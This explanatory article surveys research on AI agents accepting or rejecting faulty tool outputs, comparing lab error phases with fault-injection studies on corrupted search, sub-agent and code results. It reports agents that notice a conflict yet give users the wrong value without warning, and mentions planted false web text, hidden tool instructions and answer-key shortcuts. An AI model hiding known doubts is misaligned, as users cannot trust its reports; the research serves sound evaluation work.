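# How AI agents should recognize and doubt implausible outputs from their own tools and sensors

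## What can go wrong between the world and the agent

An AI agent is a computer system, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task by calling tools and acting on what they return. Its tools can be search engines, databases, programs that run code, cameras, thermometers or other AI systems. Sometimes a result is wrong and nothing in the returned text marks the mistake, as when a search engine returns the biography of a different person with the same name, or a temperature probe sticks at one value for a week. An instrument error is a wrong result produced by the tool, the sensor or the way the agent used it. It can look identical to a true report of something unusual, and the agent has to tell the two apart.

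A surprising result is one the agent did not expect, and it may still be true. A result is implausible when an instrument error explains it better than the state of the world does. A bank balance of zero is surprising, but whether it is implausible depends on how often people empty their accounts and how often the banking software fails.

Clinical laboratories, which analyse blood and other specimens for doctors, have worked on this problem for about fifty years. A small part of the numbers they produce is wrong, and a doctor may treat a patient based on any of them. Laboratories have developed routines for catching wrong numbers and have counted where the errors arise, so their experience is a useful guide to what an agent faces.

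### One call from question to answer

A language model by itself only produces text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes how that text becomes action. A message from OpenAI or the application's developer lists the available tools, with some documentation and the syntax each one needs. To use a tool, the model writes a message addressed to it by name. The surrounding software runs the tool, adds the response to the conversation as a new message, and runs the model again on the longer conversation. This repeats until the model marks its turn as finished. The response is the tool return. The agent has no direct access to the customer file or the cold store, only to this text about them.

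Before a reading reaches the agent, the sensor usually turns a physical quantity such as temperature into an electrical signal, electronics convert the signal into a number, and software attaches a unit, a time and the sensor's name. With a camera, a second AI model often turns the picture into labels such as "tomato" or "apple" for the agent.

Suppose an employee asks an agent how much a customer called Harbour Dental owed at the end of March. The agent picks the billing database, looks up the customer's number and writes a query with that number and a date. The database adds up the unpaid invoices and returns a list with a total, and the agent reads the total and answers. The employee could get a wrong figure that looks normal for several reasons. There may be two customers called Harbour Dental, and the agent may have picked the wrong one. The billing program may add credit notes where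 it should subtract them. The list may stop after the first hundred invoices, or the agent may read pence as pounds.

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for when a tool's output is good enough. The distance d(*o*, *o\**) between the output the agent gets, *o*, and the output it should have got, *o\**, must be less than ε, the largest error the task can tolerate. Whether it is depends on the errors in the input *i*, the context *c* (everything else the call depends on, such as the details of the task or the state of the surroundings), and the tool *t* itself.

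d(*i*, *i\**) < ε_i and d(*c*, *c\**) < ε_c and d(*t*, *t\**) < ε_t ⟹ d(*o*, *o\**) < ε

The threshold excludes harmless errors. A household robot sent for a tomato fails if its object detector labels the tomato an apple, but mislabelling a loaf of bread doesn't affect the errand. Sun and colleagues write that the output is accurate "if and only if" the three conditions hold, but their formula means only that the output is accurate if they hold. That is the safer reading, because two mistakes can cancel out, so a correct output does not prove that the input and the tool were sound.

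The formula also covers only what happens until the tool produces its output. An agent can still lose or misread a correct output after that, and laboratories count such mistakes separately.

### The laboratory's three phases

Laboratory specialists describe their work as a "brain-to-brain loop". It starts when a doctor decides to order a test, continues as the specimen is collected, identified, transported, prepared and analysed, and ends when a doctor interprets the result and acts on it. They divide the loop into three phases: preanalytical (before the measurement), analytical (the measurement itself) and postanalytical (after it). The shares in the table come from studies cited in the review *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* (Mrazek, Lippi and colleagues, 2020).

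| Phase | Share of laboratory errors | Example in the laboratory | Counterpart in a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preanalytical | 61.9–68.2% | Blood from the wrong patient | A right answer about the wrong customer, file or date |
| Analytical | 13.3–15% | A false value from the analyser | A tool that computes wrongly |
| Postanalytical | 18.5–23.1% | A wrong entry in the patient's record | A return that arrives cut short, or that the agent misreads |

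Most laboratory errors, then, happen before the analyser runs. For example, some collection tubes contain potassium-EDTA, an additive that stops blood from clotting. If some of it gets into a tube meant for another test, the potassium result comes out too high, and the calcium result comes out too low because EDTA binds calcium. The analyser has correctly measured what was in the tube. The two Harbour Dentals are the same kind of case. The database gave a correct total for the customer in the query, so an engineer who inspected it would find no fault.

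The people who collect the blood make many of these mistakes. In an observational study that Mrazek and colleagues cite, staff did not follow the guidelines for identifying the patient in up to 16% of collections. When they labelled the tubes after drawing the blood, they did it away from the patient in nearly a third of cases. Most of these lapses do no damage because the blood usually belongs to the person on the label, but when it doesn't, nothing in the specimen shows the mistake.

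Van Moll, Egberts and colleagues (2023) found an even more lopsided distribution in *The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors*, which analysed 327 incident reports that staff at the University Medical Center Utrecht had filed voluntarily. They placed 77.1% of the errors in the preanalytical phase, 13.5% in the analytical and 8.0% in the postanalytical, and could not classify the rest.

These figures are shares of errors, not of results, so they do not measure how likely a given result is to be wrong. Laboratories reject at most about 0.2% of all samples because the label is missing or names the wrong patient. The figures also cover only errors that somebody noticed, and incident reports cover only those that staff also wrote down. Most counts start when the blood is collected, which leaves out the choice of test. Mrazek and colleagues think that inappropriate choices outnumber all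 the other errors identified so far. They cite a meta-analysis in which doctors ordered unnecessary tests at a mean rate of 20.6% and failed to order necessary ones at a rate of roughly 45%. An agent makes the same kind of mistake when it searches the web for a figure that the company's own database holds, or makes no tool call when it needs one.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the tools of AI agents. Sun and colleagues sort tool errors by source without giving frequencies, but they observe that with deterministic tools, such as programs that execute code, most errors come from the input. This pattern resembles that of the modern laboratory. They expect more errors from the tool itself when it is a trained model, such as an object detector or a translator, because such models make mistakes even on perfect input.

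Most laboratory errors in the 1980s were analytical, as van Moll and colleagues recount, but automation, standardized tests and better quality control reduced these, and preanalytical errors now dominate. An agent that mostly queries databases is probably closer to today's laboratory, while one that relies on a chain of trained models may be closer to that of the 1980s. This is a guess from the analogy, and only a count of agents' errors could confirm it.

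Frequency is also a poor guide to harm. In the Utrecht reports, 10 of 252 preanalytical errors (4%) had major or disastrous consequences for the patient, compared with 8 of 44 analytical errors (18%) and 7 of 26 postanalytical errors (27%). The last two groups are small, so their exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference from the first is large. Van Moll and colleagues attribute it to when the errors are discovered. A preanalytical error often stops or delays the test, while later errors take longer to detect and more often lead to a wrong treatment.

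In the postanalytical phase, an agent is limited by how much text its model can process at once. OpenAI notes that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software truncates it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. A tool result that arrived complete and correct can therefore drop out of view an hour later, along with any warning it carried.

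### Loud and quiet failures

Two of the Utrecht incidents show why some errors are much easier to handle than others. In one, a tube of blood for blood typing disappeared after it reached the laboratory. Staff searched for it, rang the ward and asked for a new sample. In the other, a baby's lipase, an enzyme that rises when the pancreas is inflamed, was reported as 858, up from 51 the day before. The doctors suspected pancreatitis and started giving the baby extra fluid. A day later, an ultrasound showed no sign of the disease and a new test gave 41. When the laboratory repeated the analysis that had produced the 858, it got 28, and nobody could identify the cause of the error.

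The lost tube was a loud failure, one that is obvious when it happens. For an agent, this means an error message, for example that the server is down, the file does not exist, or the query contains a typo. The lipase value was a quiet failure, a wrong result in the normal format with no error message. Sun and colleagues divide handling a bad tool into detecting the failure, finding which part of the chain caused it, and choosing a remedy. An explicit error message can be enough for all three. After a quiet failure, the agent has to detect the error itself, and the models they tested in 2024 tended to copy the wrong number.

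How easy a failure is to notice depends largely on its form. A malformed query usually triggers an error message, but a well-formed query about the wrong customer does not. Other results are ambiguous. An empty list, for example, can mean that no records match or that the search never reached the records.

Faults also differ in whether they persist when the agent repeats a call. A transient fault may vanish, while a persistent one returns the same wrong result each time. The lipase error was transient. Contamination with EDTA persists as long as the laboratory tests the same tube, and goes away only when someone draws new blood. Similarly, an agent that repeats its query with the wrong customer number will get the wrong customer's balance again. To fix the error, it would have to return to the step where it looked up the number. Getting the same answer from a repeated call is therefore weak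 evidence that nothing went wrong before the call.

The failures described so far are accidental. People can also deliberately falsify what a tool returns, by planting false text on a web page or tampering with a sensor. They will choose values that look normal, so a check that works well against accidents may not catch them at all.

### Accepting a wrong result and rejecting a true one

The doctors who treated the baby for pancreatitis accepted a wrong result. The other possible mistake is rejecting a correct one. If the 858 had been real and the laboratory had dismissed it as a glitch out of caution, a sick baby would have gone untreated. The number and the previous value would have been the same in both cases.

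Potassium tests pose the same dilemma. In patients with an extremely high white blood cell count, the test can show high potassium when the level in the body is not high, and Mrazek and colleagues warn that treating this false result can be dangerous. A truly high level can stop the heart, so ignoring a high reading is dangerous too. An agent that monitors a shop's sales faces a milder version when the figure drops to zero on a Tuesday. The data feed may have broken, or a flood may have closed the shop, which the owner would want to know.

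An agent told to be more suspicious will accept fewer wrong results but reject more true ones, and which mistake does more harm depends on the task. To reduce both mistakes at once, the agent needs better evidence about the particular result.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, classes tool results, documents and search results as "conversational inputs". Claude should use good judgment about these inputs. It may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool "unless there's clear evidence it is faulty", but should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". When one instance of Claude directs others as subagents, their outputs are also conversational inputs. More detailed advice may exist or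 follow, since the document lists weighing search results of differing reliability among the subjects on which Anthropic might issue guidelines.

This rule is a sensible default, but it ties trust to the tool's reputation, and a good reputation mainly protects against analytical errors. A first-rate database will still give the wrong answer if the agent asks about the wrong customer. The rule also requires clear evidence of a fault, which a quiet failure does not provide on its own. The agent would have to look for that evidence, for example by comparing the result with something else it knows.

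OpenAI's published rules deal at length with a related problem, instructions hidden in tool outputs. The October 2025 version gives tool messages "No Authority", so a command in a web page does not bind the model unless someone entitled to give orders has delegated that power to the page. (Anthropic has a similar rule.) In one example, a company wiki contains an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication, and the model should ask the user to confirm before it changes anything. This rule does not settle whether a number in a tool message is true. The 2025 text also says the model should evaluate "the trustworthiness of both the tool itself and any specific endpoint or ...", but this advice appears in a passage about side effects, where the main concern is what the model might send out or set in motion.

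OpenAI has since revised the document. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an 18 August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. On 29 October the company reorganized the whole text around five values, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An agent that passes on a doubtful reading without mentioning the doubt would fall short of that. The chain of command, the ranking that determines whose instructions count, remains in an updated form. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found the new and old texts "philosophically and practically similar", so the treatment of tool messages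 has probably not changed much.

Both companies present these documents as statements of intent. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

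## How often agents accept wrong results, and what reduces it

Researchers measure how often agents accept wrong results through fault injection, deliberately corrupting what a tool returns and recording what the agent does with it. In an early experiment, Sun and colleagues gave a broken calculator to five language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. They generated 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7) and wrote a calculator result into each prompt. To break the calculator, they changed a digit of the correct answer, made the number far too large or too small, or flipped its sign.

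Every model was more accurate with a working calculator than with none, and less accurate with a broken one. GPT-3.5 solved 85.3% of the problems without a calculator but only 22.7% with the broken one. Gemini 1.5 lost the least accuracy, falling from 90.3% to 83.7%. The models tended to make up a justification for the wrong numbers they copied.

A warning that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers", along with a request to verify the output, helped the weaker models a lot. GPT-3.5 rose from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step, while Gemini 1.5, already at 93%, rose to 95%. Whether a model caught an error depended more on how many characters differed from the correct answer than on how far off the number was. The models caught far fewer errors in answers above a million.

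In this experiment the calculator was only text in a prompt, and the models are now several generations old. Later studies let agents make real tool calls, then corrupted the results.

### Fourteen models and three corrupted tools

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed of these, tested 14 models from the Qwen, Gemini, Gemma, GPT, DeepSeek and Muse families with three tools.

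The first tool was web search. The agents answered 418 factual questions using their own queries, and a real search service returned up to five results per query. Before the agent saw the results, another language model rewrote them to support a wrong answer the researchers had chosen in advance. For a question about the German chancellor, the confusable wrong answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The unrelated one was "11", the correct answer to a different question. The invented one was "Teslan Fengrave". When the correct answer was a date or a number, the invented value was absurd, such as the year 54543 instead of 1971.

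The second tool was a sub-agent, another language model to which the agent could delegate reading. The task was to summarize three named documents, and the sub-agent returned five sentences on each but not the source text. The researchers either replaced a main claim with a false one or kept the true claims and added a false one. For example, they changed one summary to claim that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used convolution instead of attention, the mechanism it is known for.

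The third tool ran code. The agents had 300 one-step calculations to do, and the researchers multiplied or divided every number in the program's output by

*r* = 1 + *p*/100

where *p* lay between 1 and 100 for mild errors and between 101 and 10,000 for severe ones. In half the problems they also flipped the sign. A mild error could therefore double or halve the answer, and a severe one could make it a hundred times too large.

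All of these faults were persistent. An agent that repeated its request got the same false summary or the same factor, and the researchers also edited the results of new searches. With the code executor, however, an agent could have found the factor by running a program that printed the number 1, since the output would have been the factor itself.

Yang and colleagues report two rates:

- adoption rate = runs in which the agent's final answer uses the planted content ÷ runs in which that content reached the agent
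- override rate = the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts

The second rate is needed because people give agents tools to supply what the model doesn't know. An agent that accepts a wrong search result about an unfamiliar fact may have had no way to know it was wrong. The override rate covers only cases where the model had a better answer of its own.

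### How often the wrong result reached the answer

| Tool | Planted content | Mean adoption | Mean override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Confusable value | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Unrelated value | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Web search | Invented or absurd value | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim replaces a true one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Mild error | 35.5% | 33.5% |
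| Code executor | Severe error | 24.5% | 22.7% |

The lower rates are in some ways more worrying, because more than one search run in ten ended with an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor. Agents adopted invented values about three times as often as unrelated ones, probably because an invented name is the right type of answer and contradicts nothing the model has learned.

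The search figures may overstate how often agents would accept wrong results on the open web, where a page that still names Scholz would compete with pages that name his successor. In this test all the sources agreed, so the agent had only its memory to set against them, and believing the sources is reasonable for a fact that changes. Adoption was higher for fast-changing facts (76.6%) than for facts that never change (59.7%), but the override rate was almost the same for both (56.1% and 53.9%). All 14 models knew without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the edited results.

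The code executor results are harder to excuse because the models could solve most of the problems themselves. The four GPT models in the main test solved 85.2–93.6% of the problems alone, but they gave the executor's corrupted number on 49.1–60.2% of the problems they could solve. Models did better where a rough check was easy. Across all 14 models, the adoption rate for mild errors was 13.0% for addition and 57.1% for logarithms. The rate was 14.7% when the corrupted number had the wrong sign and 56.3% when its sign was right.

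No model reliably rejected errors from all three tools. Muse Glimmer adopted only 4.9% of the mild errors from the code executor but 67.7% of the confusable search results. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest adoption rate for search results, 41.1%.

Yang and colleagues also ran four larger models, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 90 of the search questions with confusable values. Adoption ranged from 48.9% for Grok 4.6 to 59.3% for Sonnet 5, and override from 33.3% to 40.0%. Each model answered each question only once with the corrupted search, and the confidence intervals for adoption are at least 20 percentage points wide, so these results don't reliably rank the four models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, whose rates could be quite different.

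Agents also accepted wrong results on harder tasks. In one set, the agent had to look up a fact and then calculate with it. Six models averaged over 98% accuracy with correct results. With both tools corrupted, they averaged 26.2% when a sub-agent supplied the fact and 19.8% when web search did. The highest adoption rate in the study, 94.7%, came from multiple-choice questions about long documents that the agent knew only through a sub-agent's report. This rate is weaker evidence of gullibility than it seems, because the models had little basis for doubting the report. Without it, they answered only 40.3% of the questions correctly, with four options to choose from.

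One comparison suggests that the tool call itself matters. The researchers gave six models the same wrong numbers without a tool call, either as something the user had said or under a heading marked as context. Adoption of the code executor's numbers fell from 40.2% to 1.8% and 3.8%, respectively, but adoption of numbers from search results did not fall. Agents may give more weight to a number from a program they have just written and run than to the same number in a user's message. Some of the adoption may also come from following instructions, because the prompt in the tool condition told the agent to use the tool to solve the problem. In either case, a test that only pastes numbers into a prompt can make an agent look much safer than it is.

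### Noticing the conflict and not mentioning it

The agents often noticed something odd about the wrong results they repeated. Nearly every model called the code executor more times when the tool's output was corrupted than when it was correct, as if trying to work out what was wrong.

The reasoning that some models write before answering gives more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues looked at runs in which the model ended up giving the wrong value, and had another language model mark whether the final stretch of reasoning mentioned a conflict or the correct value. The two Qwen models, whose full reasoning is visible, produced these figures:

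| Model and tool | Mentioned a conflict | Mentioned the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think, code executor | 87.9% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think, code executor | 96.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think, search | 49.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think, search | 59.3% | 28.5% |

In nearly three quarters of the calculations that Qwen3-30B-Think got wrong in this way, it had written the right answer shortly before giving the wrong one.

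Across search and code execution, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a planted value warned that it might be wrong. Two thirds of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which gave one in about half of the search runs where it repeated a planted value. Without Muse Glimmer, the rate was 1.5%. The required format does not explain the low rate, because agents had to end with a line giving the final answer but could write anything above it.

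The figures for noticing are less reliable than those for warning. The conflict label also covered remarks about rounding or formatting. When people checked a sample of the search traces, they agreed with the labelling model 87.8% of the time, and in most of the disagreements only the model had marked a conflict. GPT and Gemini models expose only summaries of their reasoning, and the Gemini summaries were missing for most runs. GPT-5.4 mini mentioned a conflict in 4.1% of its code runs, but a summary can omit doubts that were in the full reasoning.

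Even if the Qwen results considerably overstate the problem, they change what needs fixing. A better detector would do little for a model that detects the error and still gives the user the wrong number.

### Instructions in the prompt

Yang and colleagues tried several remedies and, for most of them, also measured accuracy when the tool was working properly. The cheapest was an extra instruction in the prompt, which they tested in three versions on six models:

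- *Compare* told the agent to check the result against what it already knew and against the requirements of the task.
- *Verify* told it to respond to a conflict with one substantially different check, such as a search that looks for independent counterevidence, instead of repeating the original call.
- *Disclose* told it to state competing claims to the user and explain which one it had used.

In the table, each cell gives accuracy with correct results, followed by adoption of confusable values or mild errors.

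| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

*Verify* offers the best trade-off, since it reduced adoption of wrong results with all three tools and had almost no downside. *Compare* reduced it further for search and the sub-agent but also made agents doubt correct results. With search, most of the average drop came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models each lost less than one point. With the sub-agent, the losses were spread over more models.

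The gains in search are smaller than the table suggests, because the instructions also changed which questions led to a corrupted result. On questions where the planted value reached the agent both with and without the instruction, *compare* reduced adoption by 5.3 points, *verify* by 4.0 and *disclose* by 2.9. But the test put *verify* at a disadvantage, because the researchers also corrupted the follow-up searches. On the real web, a second search might well find the right answer.

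Adoption is a poor measure of *Disclose*, because an answer that commits to the wrong value but warns the user still counts as adoption. *Disclose* therefore looks weakest, even though an answer with a warning is much more useful than one without.

The effects also varied between models. *Verify* cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption with the code executor from 60.4% to 31.3% but made no difference to Gemma 4 31B. With the sub-agent, it raised Qwen3-30B's adoption from 42.2% to 49.1%. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that an instruction to check each result did not change how often the agent noticed a fault. Developers would have to test such an instruction on the model they plan to use before relying on it.

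### Reliability labels

Tool providers could label each result with its reliability. Yang and colleagues added such labels to corrupted search results and told agents to consider them. A "low" reliability label reduced the mean rate at which agents adopted the wrong values from 75.4% to 70.3%, while a "high" label left it at 74.9%. Numerical scores had less effect, and agents still adopted 71.5% of the wrong values when the stated reliability was 0.10. The named source made little difference, with adoption at 72.4% for results attributed to Wikipedia and 71.1% for those attributed to the social network X. Without the instruction to consider the labels, no label had a statistically significant effect on average.

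The experiment put labels only on wrong results, so it did not test how this remedy affects an agent's handling of correct ones. A "low" label on a correct result might make an agent discard it.

### Further training

The researchers also retrained three open-weight models on search tasks. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate successful runs. One version used only runs with correct search results, and a "recovery" version added runs in which the model had resisted a wrong one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer a response that resists a corrupted result over one that doesn't. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model attempt each question several times and rewards correct answers, whether the search results are right or wrong.

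Each cell shows the change in accuracy when results are correct, followed by the change in adoption, both in percentage points. A useful method would leave the first number near zero and make the second strongly negative.

| Method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| Fine-tuning with recovery | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
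| DPO | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

None of them did. Only DPO reduced adoption in all three models, and in two of them the reduction was small enough to be due to chance. Examples of successful resistance made two of the models more likely to adopt wrong results. A fifth method, distillation, which trains a model on its own answers with a second model as teacher, did worst. Gemma 4 12B's accuracy when given correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and its adoption rose slightly.

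The training sets were small, with 258 example runs in the larger fine-tuning set and 327 pairs for DPO. A few hundred examples in a standard recipe are not enough, but a developer with far more data might get better results.

### Steering the model from inside

The last remedy changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Yang and colleagues first found that these numbers differ between correct and corrupted results even when the model accepts both. A simple classifier that read the activations just after the first result from the code executor could tell the two apart almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 to 1.000 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The activations therefore contain information that could be used to detect corrupted results, though this does not prove that the model "knows" a result is wrong.

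To use it, the researchers took the average difference between the activations after corrupted and after correct results, and added a multiple of that difference while the model wrote its response. With a small multiple, Qwen3-30B's adoption rate on 100 new problems fell from 58% to 45%, its accuracy with corrupted results rose from 23% to 29%, and its accuracy with correct results stayed at 100%. With a multiple four times as large, adoption fell to 3%, but accuracy with correct results fell to 10%.

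The other two models gained less. A small dose reduced Gemma 4 31B's adoption from 28% to 25% and its accuracy with corrupted results from 17% to 7%. The model gave the planted number slightly less often but other wrong numbers more often. Adoption can therefore fall without the agent becoming more reliable, so a test has to measure accuracy as well.

### When a broken tool is worse than none

An agent that rejects a bad result still has to answer. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked whether such an agent would have done better with no evidence. They kept the agent's instructions, permitted actions and number of steps the same, and varied only whether the tool returned faithful evidence, misleading evidence or none.

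The main task was HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

| What the tool returned | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful evidence | 44.8 | 39.1 | 65.8 |
| No evidence | 22.3 | 2.9 | 52.7 |
| Misleading evidence | 4.7 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

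GPT-4o could answer about half of the questions from memory, but almost none when given misleading search results. Misleading tool outputs were also worse than no tool on a fact-checking task and in a calculator test, where Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of problems with a working calculator, 52% without one, and 14% with one that gave wrong outputs.

The misleading evidence in the table was paragraphs from the wrong pages, and an agent that replied that it found nothing got no credit under F1. Some of the drop in scores may therefore come from agents giving up rather than believing something false. In a milder version of the test, which used pages closely related to the question, Qwen2.5-7B still scored only 9.5, well below its 22.3 with no evidence.

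Results depended most on whether the bad evidence continued. When only the first search was misleading and later ones were faithful, Qwen2.5-7B's score recovered to 39.1. An agent can recover from a temporary fault like this if it keeps searching.

Zhang and colleagues tried two fixes. Warning the agent in its prompt about unreliable tools brought modest gains. The second fix was a filter that repeated each query and accepted the result only if the answers agreed well enough. With Qwen2.5-7B and heavy corruption, the filter rejected nearly every bad result and let none through by mistake. The agent's answers still improved only a little, because without the rejected evidence it had to answer from memory, which scored about 22 points. The filter made answers worse with Llama-3.1-8B, which could answer almost nothing from memory.

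They also found that hedging is a poor sign that an agent doubts a result. Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail in runs where it hedged more after the first search. It could express uncertainty without acting on it, much as the Qwen3 models wrote down the right value and then gave the wrong one.

All the models in this study date from 2024, and GPT-4o was the only large one, so the collapse may not be the same size in current models. The comparison still applies, because an agent's improvement with a working tool does not show whether the tool is worth having when it sometimes fails.

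### Whether stronger models defer more

In a small experiment, Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found that agents built on better models accepted wrong tool results more often. The agents sorted research papers into 40 subject classes using a tool that was often wrong. The tool was a graph neural network, a trained model that classifies a paper using its citation links and its content.

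When the agent was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, its final answer matched the tool's about 60% of the time. The rate was 97% with 3 billion parameters and 98% with 7 billion. The tool also returned a score indicating when its classification was likely to be wrong. The largest agent could make six calls per paper, but it made exactly one in 83% of cases.

Wang and Vemuri treat this as blind deference that does increasing harm, but following the tool was better than the alternative the agent had. For papers whose neighbours in the citation network mostly belonged to the same class, the tool, a neural network, was right 71% of the time. The agent's own reading of the title and abstract was right 42% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter agent that could instead look up the neighbours' classes was right 81% of the time, but that was in a separate run, and the agent with the neural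 network could not look them up.

Results from two models in other families support the same point. Mistral-7B agreed with the tool 53% of the time and OLMo-2-7B 60%, so they were more independent, but they were also less accurate. They scored 32% and 36%, while the tool scored 49% on the same papers.

Deference still reduced the agent's performance. Someone who knew in advance which method would be right for each paper could have beaten the 7-billion-parameter agent by 12 to 22 points. Wang and Vemuri tried to achieve this gain with rules based on information available at the time, such as the tool's confidence and how far the neighbours disagreed. They estimated that the best such rule would recover between a sixth and a third of the possible gain. A more sceptical attitude would not have given the agent the good evidence it lacked about which individual results to doubt.

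Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer wrong results, though not with every tool. This is compatible with Wang and Vemuri's finding, because Wang and Vemuri measured agreement with a tool that was usually better than the agent, and their largest model was smaller than any Gemma or Qwen model that Yang and colleagues tested. Wang and Vemuri's 1.5-billion-parameter model departed from the tool partly through incompetence, since doing so made it less accurate.

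### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often let users switch this on or off. The evidence is mixed on whether this helps an agent catch a wrong result, though it ought to, because it lets the model work out the answer for itself.

Two groups besides Yang, Sun and Kraishan made the comparison. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, ran 24 models on simulated service tasks and other problems while injecting faults into the tools. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected faults into agents that worked with files and databases.

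| Study | What it measured | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Correct answers with a broken calculator | Better for all five models; GPT-3.5 rose from 23% to 46% |
| Sun and colleagues | Correct verdicts on whether to accept the calculator's output | Better for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, worse for the other three; GPT-3.5 fell from 79% to 70% |
| Yang and colleagues | Adoption of confusable values and mild errors by two Qwen3 models | Lower with all three tools, by 3 to 19 points |
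| Wang and colleagues | Loss of task success when tools are faulty | Smaller for some models, larger for others |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Wrong answers stated as fact | Removing reasoning raised them by 8.3 points |
| Kraishan | Whether the agent treated a faulty result as a problem | 9.3 points less often; recovery no better |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. In the *AgentNoiseBench* service tasks, faulty tools lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's task success by 23 points without reasoning and 16 with it. Qwen3-Max's success fell by 23 points without reasoning and 31 with it. But Qwen3-Max started from a much higher score with reasoning, and even with faulty tools it succeeded in 56% of tasks, compared with 34% without reasoning, so a user would still prefer the reasoning version. The benchmark's faults also included visible errors and missing data, so the results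 don't show how reasoning affects quiet failures alone.

In studies that looked at the final answer, reasoning mostly helped, and it helped most when the model could derive the answer itself. Even then, there were exceptions. When the code executor made severe errors, Qwen3-30B adopted the wrong result 30.9% of the time with reasoning and 26.8% without it, a difference that could be chance. The Qwen traces also show that a model can work out the right value and still not use it.

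The drop in correct verdicts in the calculator experiment came instead from copying errors. When the models reasoned before accepting or rejecting an output, most of their mistakes were rejections of correct numbers. They had miscopied the equation into their working, solved the wrong problem, and concluded that the calculator was wrong.

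## When agents reject or ignore correct results

The models that wrongly blamed the calculator had at least considered its number. An agent can also ignore a correct result and carry on as if it had never arrived. Rejecting and ignoring need different remedies. An agent that rejects correct results is too suspicious, or suspicious of the wrong things. If it ignores a result, its level of suspicion hardly matters, because it never judges whether the result is true.

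### Solutions that agents found and left unused

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with useful information they are not looking for. For each task in three sets, they put a complete, correct solution where the agent was likely to see it. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents run everyday errands such as sending messages through simulated apps, it was an extra command, described in its documentation as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

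The researchers counted how often the solution appeared in a tool's output, and how often the agent acted on it, even if only by opening the file. The ranges cover OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training on terminal tasks.

| Task set | Solution appeared | Agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 78.6–81.2% of runs | 37.1–50.3% of runs |
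| SWE-Bench Verified | 53.4–98.2% | 5.9–17.4% |
| AppWorld | 90.8–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

In AppWorld, a command that would have given gpt-oss-120b the full answer to each task appeared in 97.5% of its runs, but the model called it in only 0.5%. It solved 40.5% of the tasks without the command and 43.1% with it. On Terminal-Bench, where the model used the solution more often, its success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.9%.

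### Restraint or inattention

Agents that rarely use a file containing the answer might be behaving well. Such a file looks like an answer key, and a student who found one before an exam would be right to leave it alone. Developers also try to stop their models from using shortcuts to get high scores.

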